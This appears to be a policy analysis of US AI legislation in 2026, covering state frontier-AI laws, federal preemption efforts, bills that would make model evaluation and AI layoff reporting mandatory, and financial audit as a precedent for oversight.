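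The administration may have achieved more with a letter opposing a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had proposed a frontier AI bill with the same computing threshold as California's. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

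Other states kept legislating. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). States also turned towards child safety and data centres, two subjects that Trump's order had told his advisers to leave alone. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have caused this shift, but found no sign that states with more broadband money at risk had legislated less. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after Trump signed the order.

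### What the White House asked Congress to pass

The White House made the recommendations that the order called for in its four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their planning rules for data centres, and control over their own use of AI.

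The framework covers evaluation only briefly. It recommends that Congress ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any dangers, partly by consulting developers. It also recommends that Congress expand federal study of how AI changes workers' tasks. It does not propose a duty to submit models for testing or report layoffs, or a deadline for either kind of study. It opposes any new federal body with power to make rules on AI, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards.

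A framework like this does not change the law by itself. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that it would be very hard for Congress to pass anything similar, even with Republicans in control, because the disagreements do not follow party lines.

### Bills that would put evaluation into law

Two proposals by Republican senator Josh Hawley, each with a Democratic partner, would make the executive's voluntary work mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme, including classified tests, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million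 a day, which over a year would far exceed what the state laws allow for a single violation.

Under the bill, evaluation would prepare for a later law. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what the tests had found, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The harms it would assess include loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and damage to labour markets, so one programme would cover both subjects that the executive now studies separately.

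Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Mark Warner in November 2025. The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many positions they had left unfilled and how many workers they were retraining. The department would publish the results. The figures would share a weakness with those in New York's similar bill, because employers would decide for themselves which changes AI caused.

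Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Both lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in the House on 4 June 2026. It would write existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft also included audits of the leading developers every six months (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

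Senior members of both parties criticised the draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year preemption of state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan followed on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill would have stopped other states from copying them.

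On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses this. Under "floor preemption", a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. If the federal limit for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour rule would stand, but the federal limit would override a state's 30-day rule. The laws are harder to compare when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another, for example with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement,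 in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The most realistic route to a federal AI law before 2029 is therefore a bill that Trump signs. He wants to stop states from regulating AI development, while Trahan's outline protects the stricter state laws, and neither side can easily drop its position. A deal might let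 California, New York and Illinois keep their laws and limit new state laws, though each party would disappoint some of its supporters.

The Democrats have not agreed on who will write the bill either. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes when AI systems fail or are compromised.

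Investigations will probably come before legislation, because committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on the agenda. Committees could also demand the testing framework that the White House has kept private since August. A watchdog group sued in September to get such information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

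On 24 September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Democrats will hold 30 governorships from January, up from 24, and full control of six more states, so states may well pass AI laws before Congress does.

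### The case for acting first and legislating later

Supporters of executive evaluation argue that it is quick. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models three days after their launch, while Illinois's audit law, passed the same year, does not require an audit until 2028.

They also argue that only the executive can use secrets. The National Security Agency can build a hacking test using knowledge that no legislature could publish. This is a good argument for having security agencies run the tests, but not against a statute. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the duty to take part would be public, but the tests could be classified.

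The strongest argument for executive evaluation is that rules should follow evidence. California's 2025 definition of a critical safety incident, for example, missed the attack on Hugging Face. An official can correct a definition like that in days, but only with the power to turn new evidence into rules. The White House framework opposes creating a new rulemaking body, so writing the rules would fall to regulators Congress created for other purposes. New York, by contrast, let its new AI office write further reporting rules.

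### The case that only a statute will do

Critics reply that an executive measure can end suddenly, as the reporting duty in Biden's order did when Trump revoked the order. Statutes last longer on average, though Colorado's legislature replaced its AI Act before the original took effect. To do that, legislators had to pass a new bill and the governor had to sign it, while Trump needed only his own signature to revoke Biden's order.

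The second complaint, that the executive cannot compel companies, is only partly true. The executive can sometimes block a model under an old law, as the export controls on Anthropic showed, but it has no general power to demand access to one, so it can use its strongest tool only after it has become alarmed. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the administration also has no power to override state laws. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, made the same point in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, saying that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge them.

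The most serious criticism of voluntary measures is that they reduce the pressure to pass a law. Utah's experience supports this, since the White House helped stop a bill there without having a binding federal rule to put in its place. Britain's experience is also consistent with it, as AISI has tested models for three years and the government has still not produced the AI bill it promised. But changes of prime minister could also explain the British delay, and some American evidence points the other way. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after Trump's June testing order, and Trahan toughened the bill in November despite the Accord.

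Fiefia thinks states act because Congress hasn't, and calls the states "laboratories of democracy". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objects to a freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### When voluntary practice became law

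A third view is that voluntary practice serves as a first draft of legislation. The Accord's signers wrote that it might make sense to turn their steps into law. Six practices show how often voluntary steps have become law.

| Practice | How it began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Company policies from 2023 | A duty in California, New York and Illinois |
| The threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Biden's order, since revoked | Used in all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act |
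| Reports to the Commerce Department on training and tests | Biden's order | Ended with the order |
| Government tests before release | Agreements from 2024 | Still voluntary in the United States and Britain |
| Promises to pause at certain danger points | Company policies | Weakened or dropped by four leading companies |
| Naming AI in layoff notices | A box on a New York State form | A California statute that applies from 2027 |

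Legislators copied measures that were public, specific and easy for companies to accept. Most large developers already had safety plans when California required them, and a computing threshold is easy to adopt. Legislators have not copied promises that would reduce a company's control over its product, such as access for government testers or a pause. The European Union is the exception on access. It wrote that power into its AI Act without first running a voluntary testing scheme for several years.

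The layoff notice became law for the opposite reason, because the voluntary version visibly failed. No employer ticked the box on New York's notice in its first year, and California's wording corrects the flaws that critics found in New York's. A failed experiment can therefore prepare the way for a law if outsiders can see that it failed, but Congress has little way to tell whether the secret federal testing framework is failing.

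### The precedent in financial audit

Kupor and Clayton, two of the task force's leaders, have financial audit in mind as a model, and its history supports both the optimists and the critics. In 1977 the American accounting profession set up a Public Oversight Board to supervise audit firms' reviews of one another's work, but the board could not punish anyone. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, passed a review by a rival firm as the scandal unfolded.

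Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or bar them. It stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it required a new lead audit partner every five years and audit committees of independent directors. The Accord has a board committee but none of the other safeguards.

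The act ended the profession's right to police itself, but its technical standards survived. The act required managers to report on their companies' internal controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later accepted a voluntary framework from 1992 as a basis for those reports. The new board also adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as its starting point.

If AI follows the same path, the standards the Accord's signers write could outlast the Accord, and companies might lose the freedom to choose auditors on their own terms. But Congress replaced the accountants' scheme only after 25 years and a run of corporate frauds. The hacking of Hugging Face, though serious, did not cost large numbers of Americans their savings, and so far it has led to lawsuits and a voluntary agreement.

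### What AI companies now ask for

OpenAI called in June for mandatory federal testing, and Anthropic says it wants a statutory process for blocking dangerous models. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and a spokesman said governments had "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

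Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took such statements literally. In a court filing on 28 September, he argued that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. That would amount to a licensing requirement imposed by one state court on one company, which is probably the kind of rule OpenAI would like least.

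The wider technology industry cares most about having a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said on the December panel that the question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach", and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. He warned that conflicting state rules burden small firms most and that some may withdraw from certain states. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

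The small-firm argument is weak for frontier testing, because small firms are exempt from most duties in the state frontier laws. It is stronger for laws on chatbots or hiring software, which many more businesses use. Butler thinks a federal law could give companies their common standard if it matched the strongest state protections, because states would then have less reason to add more. Companies that want a binding federal law would have to accept that standard or persuade a Democratic House to override the states with a weaker one.
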